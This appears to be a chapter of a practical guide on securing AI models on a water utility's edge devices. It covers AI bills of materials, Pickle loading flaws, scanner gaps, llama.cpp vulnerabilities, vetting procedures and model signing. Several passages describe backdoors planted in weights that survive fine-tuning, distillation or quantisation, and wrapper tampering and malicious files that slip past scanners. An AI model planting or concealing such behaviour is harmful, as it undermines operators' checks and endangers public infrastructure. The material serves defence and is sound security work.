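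SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, groups its fields into profiles by purpose. The AI fields in SPDX 3.0 cover limitations, training, safety risk and, unlike the G7 list, autonomy. A valid file can omit all of them. SPDX puts more weight on the relationships between items, such as which dataset a model learned from. According to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026), the first release candidate of version 3.1 raises the number of relationship types from 59 to 76 and adds profiles for hardware, safety and operations.

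Neither format is clearly better for the utility, and CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used one. CycloneDX is probably the easier start for a single gateway. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* makes only two of the fields at the top of the file compulsory, the format's name and its version. A short entry for the pump-fault model might look like this, with the hashes abbreviated:

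```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "model",
      "name": "Pump-fault model, 8-bit",
      "version": "3.2",
      "hashes": [ {"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "7c1e...b904"} ],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          {
            "type": "machine-learning-model",
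            "name": "Pump-fault model, full size",
            "version": "3.2"
          }
        ]
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "library",
      "bom-ref": "runtime",
      "name": "ONNX Runtime",
      "version": "1.22.0"
    },
    {
      "type": "firmware",
      "name": "Gateway firmware",
      "version": "5.1"
    },
    {
      "type": "file",
      "name": "Rule file",
      "version": "14",
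      "hashes": [ {"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "20af...6d3c"} ]
    },
    {
      "type": "device",
      "name": "Gateway, type B",
      "externalReferences": [
        {"type": "bom", "url": "gateway-b-hardware.json"}
      ]
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [ {"ref": "model", "dependsOn": ["runtime"]} ]
}
```

The "ancestors" part records the model's lineage, the reference under the device points to the hardware list, and the last line records that the model needs the runtime. One file can serve the whole fleet, with each gateway's row in the register linking to it. The entry does not show that the system can stop a pump. The utility could add that as a custom property, but other organisations' software would not look for it.

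### What 97,940 generated records contained

The utility can fill in this entry because it knows its own model. Much of the information is missing for models that other people publish. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) measures how much of an AIBOM a program can fill in from what publishers make public.

The researchers took a snapshot of 2.9 million models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. For each one, they ran a free OWASP tool that reads the model's files, settings and model card (the page on which a publisher describes a model). The tool then generates an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) in CycloneDX format and scores its completeness out of 100. The researchers did not fill in missing information by hand.

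The mean score was 54.31, and every record scored between 46.6 and 68.7. The score is a weighted sum of five categories, so the category averages are enough to rebuild the mean:

| Category | Maximum points | Average coverage | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.00 |
| Basic facts about the component | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
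| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Total before penalties | 100 | | 57.00 |

The tool then deducts 10 per cent if two or three critical fields are missing, 20 per cent if four or more are, and another 5 per cent if five or more "important" fields are missing. Multiplying 57.0 by 0.95 gives 54.2, very close to the reported mean. The typical record therefore seems to have lost 5 per cent for missing important fields and nothing for critical ones. The remaining difference of about a tenth of a point probably comes from a few records that did not incur the penalty.

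A score of 54 overstates how complete the records are. Of the 57 points, 20 come from four required items, such as the format's name, that appear in every CycloneDX file the tool writes. The model card, which contains most of what a buyer would want to know about an AI model, earns fewer than 6 of its 30 points. Only 39 per cent of the records named a dataset, 17 per cent gave technical limitations and 10 per cent included a safety-risk assessment.

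None of the 97,940 records stated how autonomous the system was, and seven model-card fields, including intended use, were also empty in all of them. These gaps are probably due at least partly to the tool, because among so many models, some publishers must have written something about intended use. Erfan and colleagues accept that the tool's method of extracting information may have influenced which fields appear. Autonomy is also hard for a publisher to state, because someone who releases a vision model cannot know whether a customer will connect it to a photo album or a car's brakes.

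The sample also does not closely match the models in cameras and pumping stations. About 84 per cent of the records described text-generation models and only about 1 per cent described image classifiers. A model that a manufacturer builds into a controller may have no public page for a tool like this to read. Compression does not seem to be the obstacle, since many of the 269 records that shared the top score were for quantised models.

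The tool checks only whether a field contains something, so a record that names the wrong training dataset can still get a perfect score. Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 descriptions went beyond placeholder text. CISA also leaves accuracy out of its minimum elements, though it suggests analysing the finished software to detect components missing from the list. The utility can check some entries itself by recalculating the model's hash or looking up the runtime's version on a spare gateway, but it has no such check for a supplier's statement about training data.

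### What a list can and cannot answer

The main argument for keeping these lists is speed. Suppose researchers report a serious flaw in one version of ONNX Runtime. With an AIBOM, the utility can search for the name and version and know within minutes whether its gateways have the flaw. If the list reliably shows that they don't, staff can avoid checking devices at 400 stations. Without a list, someone has to take a spare gateway apart in the workshop, then write to every supplier of a sealed product and wait for replies. ANSSI and CISA both say that bills of materials shorten response times. Neither gives a measurement, but they are very likely right. The same search works for a model that researchers have flagged as malicious, as long as the list includes its name, hash or lineage.

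Friedman and Leiserson also argue that buyers who can see what products contain can avoid suppliers that use poorly documented models, which gives suppliers a reason to improve their documentation. As a first step that doesn't need an agreed format, they propose contracts that require the supplier to keep its own inventory of models, data and software and use it to assess new flaws promptly. They concede that the customer would have to take the supplier's word that the inventory exists and is good enough. Such a clause may still be more realistic for a small utility, which would struggle to process AIBOMs from dozens of suppliers.

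Critics reply that the most important facts about a model are often unavailable. Tzoumas explains that training absorbs the data into the weights, and nobody can read it back out of the finished model. A technician can find an unlisted library by taking a program apart, but testing a model's behaviour gives only indirect evidence of an unlisted dataset. Even a well-kept list will therefore include components that nobody can inspect properly. Tzoumas cites Microsoft's Florence-2-large and Google's OWLv2, two vision models that suit edge devices, whose publishers have never fully disclosed their training histories.

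Friedman and Leiserson largely agree that the fields for training data and lineage will often be empty for the models most people use, because many of the biggest commercial developers treat that information as trade secrets. They would still include the fields and mark them as unknown. This does not make the model safer, but it lets a buyer comparing two cameras see which vendor disclosed more.

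AI agents raise a different problem because an agent may choose its tools while working. It might connect to different outside services from one day to the next, through a common standard such as the Model Context Protocol. The G7 list has an entry for the external services a system uses, so an AIBOM can record what an agent could reach when the AIBOM was written. The utility would need logs to record which tools the agent later chose. Friedman and Leiserson accept this limit and do not regard an AIBOM as a substitute for monitoring.

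These objections are sound, but they matter much more for some systems than for others. The pump-fault model does not choose any tools, and if the utility trains it on its own readings, the utility knows the training history. Secrecy about training data is a bigger concern for the person-detection model that came with the security cameras. The problem with agents would arise if the engineers' tablets ran an assistant that could order parts or look up manuals online. Versions, hashes, runtimes and firmware are still worth listing because they are easy to record and can be checked.

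### Signed records of how a model came about

If nobody can read the training history out of a finished model, one remedy is to record it during training and sign the record. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, in *TAIBOM*, propose a system for doing this. TAIBOM stands for "Trusted AI Bill of Materials", and the team comes from the University of Oxford and the company NquiringMinds. At the water utility it would work roughly as follows:

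1. The utility calculates a hash for each batch of sensor readings, notes where the batch came from and when, and signs the record. It groups the batches that it uses for one model into a "data pack".
2. It signs a similar record for the training code, with a link to that code's SBOM.
3. After training, it signs a record that links the new weights to the data pack and the code that produced them.
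4. A final record links the weights and their settings to the software that runs the model on the gateway.

If the utility learns in 2027 that station 88 had been sending false readings, it can follow the links from those batches to every model trained on them, and then to the gateways that run those models. It can do the same if a flaw turns up in a library it used only for training. An SBOM for the gateway would not list that library, because it was never on the gateway.

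Safronov and colleagues argue that CycloneDX and SPDX can list datasets and their hashes but lack signed links between data, code and weights. Their comparison covers four use cases on paper, and they do not report an experiment or measure how much work the extra records take. They also designed TAIBOM, so they are not neutral judges. Still, a signed record from the training run is better evidence than a form someone fills in months later. Erfan and colleagues mention AIBoMGen, a tool that follows the same principle by generating and signing the AIBOM while the model trains.

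TAIBOM detects tampering with stored data but not poisoning at the source. If the false readings from station 88 arrive before the utility signs the batch, every later check will succeed. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme assumes honest data providers and signers. They have not yet worked out how to withdraw trust from everything that depends on a compromised component. For very large datasets, they suggest signing only a sample of the blocks, which saves time but could leave a small change undetected.

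On edge devices, the chain of signed records is most likely to break when a developer compresses the model. Quantisation produces a new file with a new hash, so someone has to sign a record of that step too. Otherwise the signed history covers only the full-size model on the developer's server, not the file the gateway runs. The scheme also depends on suppliers taking part, and a company that keeps its training data secret has little reason to sign a detailed account of it.

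## Vetting models and software from suppliers

A model can have a complete bill of materials and still be dangerous to run. Vetting means deciding whether to install it. The pump-fault model is easy to vet because the utility trained it on its own readings. The language model on the engineers' tablets is more typical. Suppose it began as a free model on Hugging Face and a contractor adapted it to summarise maintenance notes.

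### From a public model to a tablet

| Step | What happens | Who could alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Base training | A developer trains a general language model and uploads it | The developer, its data suppliers, anyone who gets into its account |
| Fine-tuning | The contractor trains the model further on the utility's old notes | The contractor's staff, anyone who can edit the notes, the authors of the training software |
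| Conversion | A tool rewrites the model in a format that suits tablets | Whoever runs or maintains the tool |
| Quantisation | A tool compresses the weights | The same people, or a stranger if the contractor downloads a ready-made compressed copy |
| Packaging | An app developer combines the model with a runtime | The app developer, the authors of the runtime and of every other package in the app |
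| Operation | The tablet loads the model into memory and runs it | Whoever controls the update server, the operating system or the firmware |

The utility has a contract with one or two of these parties and has probably never heard of the rest. The publisher's name on the model doesn't help much. As *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out, the name shows who released the file but not necessarily whose work went into it. Inspecting the model at one step also leaves later steps unchecked, so even a perfect review of the base model would not cover anything the contractor did to it.

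### Files that run code when loaded

A program loads a model by turning a file back into working objects in memory. Some file formats hold only numbers and a description of the model's structure. Others can also hold instructions that the computer carries out during loading. The best-known of these is Pickle, which comes with the programming language Python. Someone who can edit a Pickle file can add an instruction that copies the user's passwords, and it will run before the model produces any output.

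Safer formats have existed for years, but Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found Pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3 per cent). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

The main alternatives are Safetensors, GGUF and ONNX, all designed to hold data and no code. Safetensors stores weights, GGUF is used by many programs for running language models on local hardware, and ONNX describes a model as a series of operations from a fixed list. These formats are an improvement, but *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) shows that the format alone doesn't make loading safe. The study examined Keras and Skops, two Python libraries that save models mostly as structured text and advertise secure loading,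 and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a malicious model file run code.

One of the six flaws was very simple. Keras has a "safe mode" that blocks embedded code, but it had no effect on files in an older Keras format, and users who switched it on got no warning of this. Keras's developers had fixed all three flaws in Keras by version 3.11.3, and version 0.12.0 of Skops fixed at least two of the others. During the discussions, Google's security team told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary" any more.

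A file that contains only data can also exploit a bug in the program that reads it. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-33298*, a GGUF file with carefully chosen dimensions could get past the memory checks in builds of llama.cpp, a popular runtime for language models, before b7824. Willison's *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* describes similar bugs found in 2024, which the developers patched within six days. The utility should still prefer data-only formats such as GGUF, because an attack through them requires a bug, which developers can fix, whereas an attack through Pickle uses a normal feature of the format.

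### What scanners miss

If a model is available only in Pickle, the utility can use a restricted loader, which refuses any instruction outside an approved list. PyTorch, the AI framework that made Pickle models common, has one built in. A restricted loader can also refuse harmless models that need unusual instructions. Qin and colleagues cite a test in which a research tool called PickleBall refused 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 of the 51 models from YOLO, a family of object detectors often used with cameras.

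A scanner examines the file without loading it and reports anything suspicious. Hugging Face scans uploads this way and displays the results. Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and found that they raised false alarms and missed attacks. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files, and another scanner flagged nearly all of them. Hugging Face had labelled 21 files in the sample "unsafe", and by this count all 21 were false alarms. Staff who see many such warnings will learn to ignore them.

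The missed attacks are more worrying. None of the three scanners could read a set of files that packaged Pickle content in a way AI frameworks accept. One also missed every example of a newly discovered technique for disguising which function a file will call. Digregorio and colleagues showed that an attacker could share files exploiting their Keras and Skops flaws on Hugging Face without its scanners detecting them.

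Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, did much better. It caught all 92 malicious models in their test set and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of 959 harmless ones. It will probably do worse in practice, because the researchers also built the test set and attackers have not yet had time to adapt to the scanner.

Even a perfect scanner of this kind would miss a model that has learned to do the wrong thing. If someone trains a camera's model to ignore people in yellow jackets, the training slightly changes the numbers in the file but adds no suspicious instructions.

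### Flagged models in open-source projects

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, October 2026) investigated where flagged models end up. The study took 16,977 model names from Insights DB, a database that the security company Protect AI builds by scanning Hugging Face. A model counted as flagged if it was in the database in January 2026. Models are flagged for three kinds of problem: files that can run code when loaded, hidden changes to a model's structure that manipulate its output, and unsafe operations that run while the model is in use.

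| Where they looked | Flagged models found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 projects |
| Projects that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Models fine-tuned from flagged ones | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Web apps on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

The 22.1 per cent is the share of flagged models that at least one project mentions. The study did not measure the share of projects that use a flagged model. The flags come from automatic scans and some are probably wrong, so a flagged model is not necessarily malicious. The total also depends on the scanner's criteria. Digregorio and colleagues cite an April 2025 count, also from Protect AI, of 51,700 models with "unsafe or suspicious" issues, three times as many as in the later study.

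Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub for each model's exact name to find where it was used. This search misses programs that assemble the name at runtime, renamed copies of the model, and all private code, including most of what suppliers put in cameras and controllers. It can also count mentions that pose little danger. The most-mentioned model, with 976 appearances, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. The researchers consider their figures a probable lower bound on exposure. That seems right for mentions, but the number of projects in danger could be higher or lower.

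Excluding models made for testing, the most widely used flagged model is a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads. It appears in 449 projects, and other developers have fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which had moved to Safetensors. A customer who buys a product containing one of the other 20 may see a different model name and not connect it to the original warning.

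The second half of the study covers how developers load these models. The researchers converted 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, excluding test code, into graphs of how information moves through the program. They used software to find structures that recurred around the flagged names. After they merged duplicates, 195 patterns remained, and none included a check of the model's origin or hash. Some patterns had a condition before the loading step, but only for practical matters such as whether the file was already on the computer.

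This is limited evidence about developers in general. Every project in the sample mentions a flagged model, so developers who vet their models carefully are likely to be missing. A search for common patterns will also miss checks that only a few projects make. As Nguyen and colleagues accept, validation may also happen elsewhere, for example in a separate company system.

A follow-up analysis of 289 of the models is more useful to a buyer because the researchers compared the reason for the flag with the way the code loaded the file. They found 553 places where the two matched, such as a Pickle warning on a model that the program loaded without protection. Of the 533 places that involved code running when the file loaded, 261 used a function with a safety setting that the developer had left out or turned off, so a one-line change would have reduced the risk in about half of them.

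### Behaviour hidden in the weights

An attacker who trains or edits a model can plant a backdoor. For example, the language model on the tablets might correctly summarise all notes except those that mention a particular valve, which acts as the trigger. The contractor's fine-tuning may not remove such a backdoor. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which planted behaviour survived fine-tuning and even safety training. In another experiment, a backdoor passed from a large model to a smaller one through distillation, in which the small model learns to imitate the large one. Developers often use distillation to make models for small devices. The researchers built these backdoors to last, so the results don't show that backdoors are common or that they always survive.

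Quantisation can also change a model's behaviour. Suppose the quantised format can store only multiples of 0.01. A weight of 0.1249 becomes 0.12 and a weight of 0.1251 becomes 0.13, so the gap between them grows from 0.0002 to 0.01. Most of these rounding errors cancel out across millions of weights, but some push the model's answer across a threshold. A pump fault that the full-size model scored just above the alarm level may then score just below it.

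An attacker who knows how a file will be compressed could, in principle, exploit the same rounding by choosing weights that make the model behave normally at full size and misbehave only after compression. Even thorough tests of the full-size model would not reveal the problem. For most utilities, an accidental loss of accuracy is much more likely than this kind of sabotage. Testing the compressed file is the remedy for both.

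### Tracing a model's ancestry

Suppliers often leave a model's lineage out of the bill of materials, so researchers have tried to work it out from the model itself. In April 2026, Cisco released Model Provenance Kit, a free tool for doing this (Help Net Security, *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, 2026).

The tool first compares the two models' published settings, such as the number of layers. If these do not show whether the models are related, it compares the weights in five ways. One checks whether the weights in matching layers are correlated, because models trained separately should show almost no correlation, even if their designs are identical. The tool combines the results into a score between 0 and 1 and treats 0.70 or more as a sign of shared ancestry.

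Cisco tested the tool on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and it misjudged only four. It recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantised copy. The four errors all involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to four. A developer might make such a change to fit a model onto a small device. The tool also works only on transformers, the design behind most language models, and it needs the weights, so the utility could use it on the tablets' model but not on a sealed camera.

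Chang and colleagues, from Cisco and the company VAIL, then tested whether they could still detect a model's ancestry after another company had retrained and renamed it. They chose NVIDIA's Nemotron models because NVIDIA documents which of them started from the weights of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. For each Nemotron model, they listed the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many were Qwen.

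| Documented origin of the Nemotron model | Qwen share of its neighbours, by weights (Cisco) | Qwen share of its neighbours, by behaviour (VAIL) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama weights (Meta) | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the right order, although one examines the weights and the other the model's responses to fixed inputs. But these results are group averages, and a buyer usually wants to know about one model. With the behavioural method, the Qwen share for individual Qwen-based models ranged from zero to 54 per cent. Chang and colleagues caution that similarity does not prove descent, because models can also resemble each other through shared training data. Such a tool is best used to check whether a supplier's claims contradict the evidence.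 If a supplier claims to have trained a model from scratch and the score is 0.95, the utility has good reason to ask for an explanation.

A model's lineage also matters to utilities that must avoid technology from certain countries. Some Nemotron models, for example, have an American publisher but Chinese base weights. Chang and colleagues argue that a rule based only on the publisher's country can miss the origin of the weights. It can also exclude a foreign model that runs entirely on the customer's hardware, where its publisher cannot reach it. If the concern is remote access, a better test is who can update the device.

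### Flaws in runtimes

The runtime deserves as much scrutiny as the model. One runtime, llama.cpp, is used in popular desktop programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, and in some Android apps. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, two researchers from the security company Cyera presented ten flaws in it. They had looked for places where the program miscalculates the size of its data or frees memory that another part of the program is still using (Tokarev and Itach, 2026, *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*).

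The two most serious flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity. They are in the server that comes with llama.cpp, and an outsider can reach them only if the operator has switched on a feature that unloads the model when it is idle. In tests, the researchers controlled what the server read from memory in about 1 of every 100 attempts, but did not go on to run their own code. On Android, they ran code with the app's permissions by exploiting a flaw in a sample program that developers had copied into dozens of other projects. llama.cpp's developers replaced the sample in December 2025, but this only partly fixed the flaw and left the copies unchanged. An app on the utility's tablets might contain a copy that its bill of materials doesn't list.

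Tokarev and Itach reported the first flaw in July 2025. The project closed several of their reports without a fix, and the flaws had no entries in the public CVE catalogue until another company, VulnCheck, reserved numbers for them in May 2026. Until then, a customer searching for known flaws would have been unlikely to find them. When the researchers checked again on 1 June, five of the ten were still unpatched, so they published their own patches. One of the fixed flaws, which could leak data from memory, affects builds from b4882 up to but not including b8487, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* (2026).

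Newer builds can also introduce flaws. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) describes another critical flaw, published on 26 November, which could let an attacker crash or take over llama.cpp's RPC server, an optional network component. It affects builds from b11450 up to the fix in b12658, so a tablet with an older build would not have it. The utility therefore has to compare its build number with each report. It can also avoid several of these problems by switching off features it doesn't need. Tokarev and Itach advise operators to leave the idle feature off on any server that accepts untrusted requests, and never to expose the server to a network without a login.

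### Compromised packages, firmware and hardware

A developer who uses a safe model and a sound runtime can still install a package that someone has tampered with. Nguyen and colleagues mention an attack on the widely used YOLO software. The attackers targeted the parts of the package that download and load models, and used them to run malware that mined cryptocurrency. Scanning the model would not have detected the malicious code, which was in the program that loaded the model.

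The operating system, drivers and firmware sit below the packages. On 29 October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a report on how attackers could sabotage a model by tampering with these layers. Garland (2026) writes in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* that NVIDIA took part in the demonstration. The computer has to copy the model's weights into memory to use them, and whoever controls the lower layers can change them there without touching the model file, so the file's hash would still match the register. According to Geller (2026) in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, Eclypsium warned that a subtle change could lead a code-writing model to produce insecure code.

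Eclypsium sells firmware protection, and its report focuses on the large systems that run advanced models. The reasoning also applies to a gateway, although an attacker who already controls a gateway's firmware has easier ways to cause harm than editing a pump-fault model, such as sending false readings.

Tests at NVIDIA suggest how an intruder might get that far. Many servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators repair the machine remotely. The testers broke into one and used it to reach the server's main operating system without a username or password. Secure boot, which checks each stage of start-up, was already off, but the testers say they could have turned it off through the controller if no password protected the firmware settings. A utility that puts AI servers in its larger stations should ask whether the servers have such a controller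 and keep it off any network that outsiders can reach.

### An acceptance procedure

No single check covers all of these risks, so the utility needs a fixed procedure for every new model. For the tablets' language model, it could go like this:

1. **Choose the source.** Staff download the model from the original developer's account and check the spelling of the name, since attackers publish lookalikes. They avoid compressed copies from strangers and ask the contractor to do the compression. They also look up the model and its known ancestors in public databases of flagged models.
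2. **Pin the version.** A model's name on Hugging Face normally leads to the latest upload, which may change overnight. Each upload also has its own fixed identifier, and Hugging Face recommends using it. Staff do the same for the runtime and other packages, and keep their own copy of everything.
3. **Prefer formats that hold only data.** If the model exists only in Pickle, a technician converts it to Safetensors or GGUF on an isolated computer that holds no passwords and has no network connection. The original file never goes near a tablet.
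4. **Scan.** Staff run at least two scanners on the model, check the packages for known flaws and investigate every warning. A file that a scanner cannot open counts as a failure.
5. **Test the converted file.** The tests use the compressed model, with the same runtime and type of tablet that the engineers will use.
6. **Approve.** A named person reads the results, records the hash of the tested file in the register and accepts any remaining risk in writing. The utility then signs the file, so that devices can refuse anything else.

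The fifth step takes the most work. Suppose the utility runs 300 old notes, each containing a safety warning, through both versions of the model. The full-size version leaves out the warning in nine summaries and the compressed version in 12. The totals differ by only three, but a note-by-note comparison might show that the compressed version dropped eight warnings that the full-size version kept, and kept five that the full-size version dropped. Those eight notes are worth reading because they may have something in common, such as an abbreviation that the compressed version no longer handles.

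A model can also pass the test and still be faulty. One that drops the warning from 1 per cent of notes has about a 5 per cent chance of handling 300 notes without an error (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Testing more ordinary notes will not reveal a backdoor if none of them contains its trigger. The utility can add unusual inputs, but it cannot test every possible input. For a safety-critical system, it should assume that the model may fail and rely on an interlock or a second sensor to limit the damage.

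The amount of testing should match the tier. An afternoon may be enough for the tablets' model, which is in the operational tier. A model that can stop a pump should get weeks of testing, including a period running beside the old version without controlling anything. Any change to the model, the compression settings or the runtime sends the file back to step 2. A quick security patch to the runtime may justify a shorter test, but not skipping it.

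### What to demand in a contract

The utility can't follow most of this procedure for its security cameras, because the model is inside the firmware and the vendor chose its source, format and runtime. The utility can best influence those choices before it signs the contract, and it can ask for four things.

Vetting a supplier starts with disclosure. After the Nemotron study, Techzine suggested that customers ask vendors which base models, adaptation methods, training datasets and teacher models for distillation they used. Chang and colleagues would also ask who can access or update the product after delivery, which is probably the most important question for a camera on a utility's network. The vendor should name the runtime and its version too, since it should know these even if it refuses to discuss its training data.

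The contract should also require the vendor to give perhaps 30 days' notice of new AI features, a new model or base model, different compression, or a change of runtime, so that the utility can test the update. Urgent security fixes need an exception so that the clause doesn't delay them. The vendor could send notice of these on the day of release.

A support period commits the vendor to fixing flaws until a stated date. It should cover the model and the runtime as well as the camera's own software, or the vendor could argue that it isn't responsible for a flaw in llama.cpp. This matters because half of the ten flaws were still open months after the first report. The utility should ask for a deadline for fixing serious flaws that applies even if the original project does nothing. If the cameras will be in use for ten years and the vendor offers three years of support, the utility should include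 the cost of replacing them when it compares bids.

Finally, the utility needs the right to test the software it buys. Some licences forbid customers to take software apart or publish test results. The contract should let the utility, or a specialist it hires, examine the firmware, run its own test images and share any flaws with other customers after giving the vendor time to fix them. It should also let the utility reject an update that fails these tests and keep receiving support for the version it already has.

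A utility with 400 stations may have enough bargaining power to get some of these terms, but a town with three probably won't. Small utilities can buy jointly or copy the terms a larger one has negotiated. If every vendor refuses, the utility can still buy the camera and treat it as untrusted by putting it on a separate network, blocking its internet access and keeping it out of any decision that affects a pump.

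## Signing files and verifying them on the device

Once the utility has approved a model, its gateways should run only that exact version. A digital signature can enforce this, but a model is usually a folder of weights, settings and perhaps scripts, rather than a single file. On gateway 217, the folder also holds the rule file. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format for signing such a folder as a unit. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, explains that OMS works with models of any format or size and does not alter the model's own files.

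### From a folder to one signature

The utility would sign the pump-fault bundle as follows:

1. The signing program calculates a hash of every file in the folder.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key and saves the manifest and signature together in a small separate file.

A simplified manifest might look like this, with the hashes abbreviated:

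```
pump-fault-8bit.onnx    7c1e...b904
settings.json           91d0...4e7a
rules-14.json           20af...6d3c
```

Before the gateway loads the bundle, it does the reverse:

1. It checks that the signature matches the manifest.
2. It checks that the signer is the utility.
3. It recalculates the hash of every file in its own storage.
4. It compares the results with the manifest and loads the bundle only if they all match.

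The second check is easy to forget, but it is necessary because anyone can create a key pair and put a valid signature on a malicious file. According to its documentation, Sigstore's *model_signing*, the free program that implements OMS, therefore has no default setting for this check, and users have to specify whose signature they expect.

The utility could sign each file separately instead, but then an intruder or a careless technician could combine signed files that don't belong together. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as a reason to sign the whole set. Suppose version 3.2 of the pump-fault model scores faults from 0 to 1, and its rule file stops the pump at 0.9. Version 3.3 scores faults from 0 to 100. If version 3.3 ran with the old rule file, both files would have valid signatures, but the pump would stop on almost every reading.

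A manifest also keeps updates small. If only the rules change, the utility can send the new rule file and a new signature file over the cellular link without resending the model.

### One digit in the rule file

Suppose an intruder gets into gateway 217 and changes the alarm threshold from 150 to 950 psi. The rule file's hash no longer matches the manifest, so the gateway rejects the bundle. The intruder can't fix this by editing the manifest, because the signature would then fail verification.

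If the utility had signed only the weights, the model file would be intact, its hash would match and the gateway would accept the bundle. The model would work as well as it did the day before, but the pressure alarm would never sound, because the pipes would burst long before the pressure reached 950 psi.

A utility could accidentally sign only some of its files. The rule file may be in a different folder, or an engineer may leave it out because it changes often. Sigstore's *Releases* explains that since version 1.1.0 the program has recorded which files the signer left out and can skip them automatically during verification. Another option ignores files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. Both are useful for harmless files such as version-control files, but unsafe for a folder from which the gateway reads its rules, since an intruder could add a second rule file.

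Arif, Lou and Zheng, in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (August 2026), tested how much an attacker can do with unsigned files in 15 deployments of language and vision-language models. They left the model weights unchanged and altered the wrappers (scripts that prepare the model's input and process its output) and the metadata (settings those scripts read). The altered files made harmless but visible changes, such as adding a banner or a disclaimer to the model's answers.

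In the five main deployments, the changes succeeded 91 to 100 per cent of the time without any defence. They still succeeded 75 to 82 per cent of the time when the weights or software packages were signed but the wrapper and metadata were not. The signatures probably contributed little even to this modest drop, because they had no obvious way of stopping changes to files they didn't cover. The researchers attribute results below 100 per cent to factors such as output formatting and filtering.

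Ordinary accuracy tests would probably not have caught the tampering. On a film-review classification test, for example, accuracy fell from 91.3 to 90.8 per cent.

Arif and colleagues propose signing the whole bundle, including wrappers and metadata, so that any change to them makes verification fail. This follows from how signatures work and hardly needs an experiment, but the protection depends on who signs. The attacker in the study is a developer who publishes an altered bundle and could sign it too. The utility is protected if it accepts only the original publisher's signature or, better, reviews the scripts and signs the bundle itself.

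The pump-fault model has no prompts or wrapper scripts of this kind, but its rule file has a similar role because it turns the model's output into an action. A manifest for any edge device should cover every file that can change what the device does. A signature can be valid even when the threshold it covers is badly chosen, so deciding who may approve rule changes is a separate matter.

### Own keys or Sigstore

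The utility can sign with a private key that it keeps for years, and install the matching public key on every gateway. The alternative is Sigstore, a free service that spares developers from having to look after a long-term key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how it works:

1. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or Microsoft one.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the account to a temporary key and lasts just long enough to sign a model.
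3. The program signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in a public log.
4. The signer stores the certificate and proof of the log entry alongside the model. Others can verify the signature even after the certificate has expired.

Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default for signing models. Signers have no long-lived key that could be stolen, and Sigstore's log can reveal that someone has signed a model in another person's name. The log helps only if someone checks it, so Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to monitor it for their own identity.

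Gateways can verify either kind of signature without a connection, provided they have the right files beforehand.

| | The utility's own key | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|
| What the signer has to protect | A private key | The account used to log in |
| What the gateway needs in advance | The utility's public key or root certificate | A trusted-root file and the expected signer's identity |
| What comes with each bundle | The manifest and signature, sometimes a certificate | The manifest, signature, short-lived certificate and proof of the log entry |
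| What can go out of date offline | The list of cancelled keys | The trusted-root file |

The trusted-root file contains Sigstore's own certificates and the public keys of its log. A computer with internet access fetches it automatically, but GitHub's *gh attestation trusted-root* notes that users have to supply it themselves for offline checks. The file has no expiry date, according to *Verifying attestations offline*, a guide to the same GitHub tool. It can verify signatures made before it was generated, and later ones until Sigstore changes its keys, typically a few times a year. A gateway that has been offline for a month can usually still verify new bundles, but a spare that has spent a year on a shelf may reject a genuine one. The spare also can't detect whether Sigstore has revoked a key in the meantime.

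If a gateway's clock resets after a power cut, it may treat a certificate from the utility's own system as not yet valid and refuse to load the model. A plain public key avoids this problem because it has no dates to check, but it also never expires.

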